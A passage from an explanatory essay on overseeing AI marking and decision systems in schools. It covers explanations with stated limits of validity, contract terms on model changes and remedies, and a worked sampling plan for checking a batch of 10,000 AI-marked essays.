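The card lists the limits within which the advice holds. Günther and colleagues made one for a simple model trained on German credit data. According to their card, the applicant should raise her savings to 100 Deutschmarks, and any larger amount also works as long as she doesn't open a checking account. A change of job could alter the decision. The card also describes which similar applicants would get the same advice. The researchers proved that a reader can learn something about the model in general from such an explanation if and only if it comes with a region in which it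 stays valid.

A card for a dropout warning might look like this, with invented figures:

> The system rated this pupil high-risk because of her 18 absences this term. It would have rated her medium-risk with 12 or fewer, provided she had not failed a course or changed school. Other pupils in her year with 15 to 18 absences and no failed courses would also move to medium-risk with six fewer absences.

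The pupil can't undo her absences, but a parent who knows she missed only 11 days now has a reason to check the register. The district can also test the card by inventing 50 records within its stated limits and running them through the system. Because the card applies to every record within those limits, one contrary result proves it wrong.

A second type of card is for staff who see a chart of how much each input contributed to a score. In a heart disease example, the chart appeared to show predicted risk rising with age, but for that patient it fell with age. The card adds two lines showing how far the prediction changes among the 50 most similar patients. If the lines are far apart, the reader should not draw conclusions from the chart.

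A buyer could demand the limits of validity, a list of changes that would invalidate the advice, and a warning whenever the limits are too narrow to be useful. The company can fill in the wording automatically from a template, but it has to run the extra analysis for each type of explanation. Nobody has tested whether people understand the cards better than ordinary explanations, and the cards work only for data in tables. For an essay marker, the nearest equivalent is a counterfactual checked by repeated marking, which guarantees nothing about other essays.

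### Model changes, remedies and exceptions

Nelson Mullins advises employers to write change notifications into their contracts, and schools need them for the same reason. The clause should cover new instructions, new inputs and different thresholds as well as changes to the underlying model, since they can change results just as much. It might read: "The supplier must give 30 days' notice of any change that could alter an output, and must record the version number with every output." The marking company will need a similar promise from the developer whose model it rents. The district should also require the whole batch to be marked by one version, because otherwise two pupils could compete for the same revision place with marks from different versions.

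Remedies should help the pupil first. If an appeal raises her mark above the cut-off, she should get the place even when the class is full. For a fault that affects many pupils, the Federation of American Scientists recommends suspending the system where necessary, telling families within a fixed period such as 48 to 72 hours, and publishing a summary of the correction plan. The contract can also require the company to re-mark the batch free of charge and allow the district to end the contract after a second failure.

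Fines are harder to design. Local Law 144 sets them at $500 to $1,500 per violation per day but doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advert or one applicant. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day for one violation) and points out that a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer with an embarrassing audit could therefore save money by not publishing it. A school rule can avoid this by making registration a condition of use, so a supplier who hides a bad result can't sell the product.

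Some exceptions are reasonable. A pupil with a disability shouldn't lose a reading aid because its supplier hasn't finished the paperwork, and a school may need to act on a safety alert before it can explain the alert. A university can also wait until it has accused a student of cheating before disclosing how its software works. Each exception should have an end date and appear in the register. The federation would go further and let every approval of a high-risk system lapse after three years unless the evidence supports renewing it.

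### An acceptance check for the 10,000 essays

The district must then check whether the marking company has delivered what it promised. After the company marks all 10,000 essays, and before any pupil sees a result, the district draws 300 at random from its own list. A teacher marks each essay without seeing the AI mark and then checks the record. At five minutes for the essay and two for the record, this takes 35 hours and costs $1,750 at $50 an hour. All the figures are illustrative except the probabilities.

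A record fails if the marks for each criterion don't add up, the model version is missing, a quoted passage isn't in the essay, or a reason contradicts the mark scheme. The district accepts the batch only if none of the 300 records fails. The reasoning behind that number is short:

1. Suppose that 1% of all the records are faulty. The chance that one random record is sound is 0.99.
2. The chance that all 300 are sound is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, which is about 4.9%.
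3. If more than 1% are faulty, the chance is lower still. At 3%, it is about one in 9,000.

A batch with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass less than 5% of the time, which is what it means to be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. When the checks find no failures, dividing 3 by the number of checks gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at that confidence level. A batch of 10,000 records that passes could still contain almost 100 faulty ones, so pupils need an appeal process even when the checks find no failures.

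Allowing no failures is unfair to good suppliers, because a batch with a failure rate of only 0.2% would fail this check nearly half the time. The district can make the check fairer, without weakening its protection against bad batches, by reading more records and allowing one or two failures.

| Records checked | Failures allowed | Chance that a batch with 1% faulty passes | Chance that a batch with 0.2% faulty passes | Hours |
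|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 5% | 55% | 35 |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 76% | 55 |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 87% | 73 |

The district has to choose a row before it starts. It should also limit repeat attempts, because if 1% of the records in a batch are faulty, three tries, each with a fresh sample, give the batch a 14% chance of passing at least once.

The marks themselves need a looser standard, since good teachers disagree. Suppose the contract promises that at least 80% of the AI's marks will be within two marks of a teacher's. To pass, the system should then have to come that close on at least 252 of the 300 essays, or 84%. A system whose true rate was exactly 80% would reach 240 about half the time, but would reach 252 less than 5% of the time.

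A random sample can miss a fault that affects a small group. If the system mishandles 40 of the 200 essays by pupils still learning English, those 40 make up 0.4% of the batch, and a sample of 300 would miss all of them about 30% of the time. Twenty extra essays randomly chosen from that group would include at least one mishandled essay about 99% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the teacher notices every fault in the records she reads. If she notices only half, a clean result shows that the failure rate is below about 2%, not 1%. The district can measure how many faults she notices by adding 20 deliberately faulty records to the pile and counting how many she finds.

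Hidden influences are the extreme case, because she may notice none of them. If predicted marks lowered 1,000 pupils' results by two marks each, about 30 of those essays would be in the sample. Each could have a true comment about missing evidence and a mark within two of the teacher's, so all 30 would pass. Checking 3,000 records this way wouldn't help, because the fault shows up only when the same essays are marked with and without the predicted mark. The district still needs the planted-cue test, which makes that comparison.

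After any announced change, the district should repeat both checks before it uses new marks. If the company updated its system every month, the record checks alone would take 420 hours a year, half the time needed to mark all 10,000 essays by hand. The contract should therefore allow perhaps two updates a year, apart from urgent security fixes. Between updates, the monthly rerun of old essays can check for unannounced changes.

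### Districts that can't test for themselves

The check isn't worthwhile for a district with 300 practice essays, because it would take 35 hours and teachers could mark all the essays by hand in 25. Small districts also have less bargaining power and may have nobody who can run a planted-cue test.

A ministry, state or consortium can do most of the checking once for all its districts. If 40 districts each carried out the full check, it would take 1,400 hours. A shared check takes 35 hours, and each district could then spend three and a half hours checking 30 of its own essays, for a total of 175 hours including the shared check. Finding no faults in 30 records shows only that the failure rate is below about 10%, but 30 records are enough to catch set-up errors that affect nearly every essay, such as the wrong mark scheme. The shared check can't catch those errors because each district has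 its own upload form and settings.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes an optional list of approved suppliers. A supplier would submit its evidence to the state, and districts could buy from the list without repeating the whole review. Districts could also choose an unlisted product if they reviewed it fully themselves. The federation also wants states to help small suppliers with the paperwork, since otherwise the list might favour large companies with legal departments. Universities could run some of the tests, and a secure system could let them use pupils' work without taking copies.

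Shared testing also means that one careless tester can mislead 40 districts at once. New York's department had an arrangement to get expert help from the city's technology office but, according to Nelson Mullins, didn't consistently use it. A ministry that builds its own marking software, as Singapore's has, should have someone else test it. The tester should publish each result with the version number and the date, and leave old results online. A district can then compare the version in its records with the version that passed, and ask for a new test if they differ.
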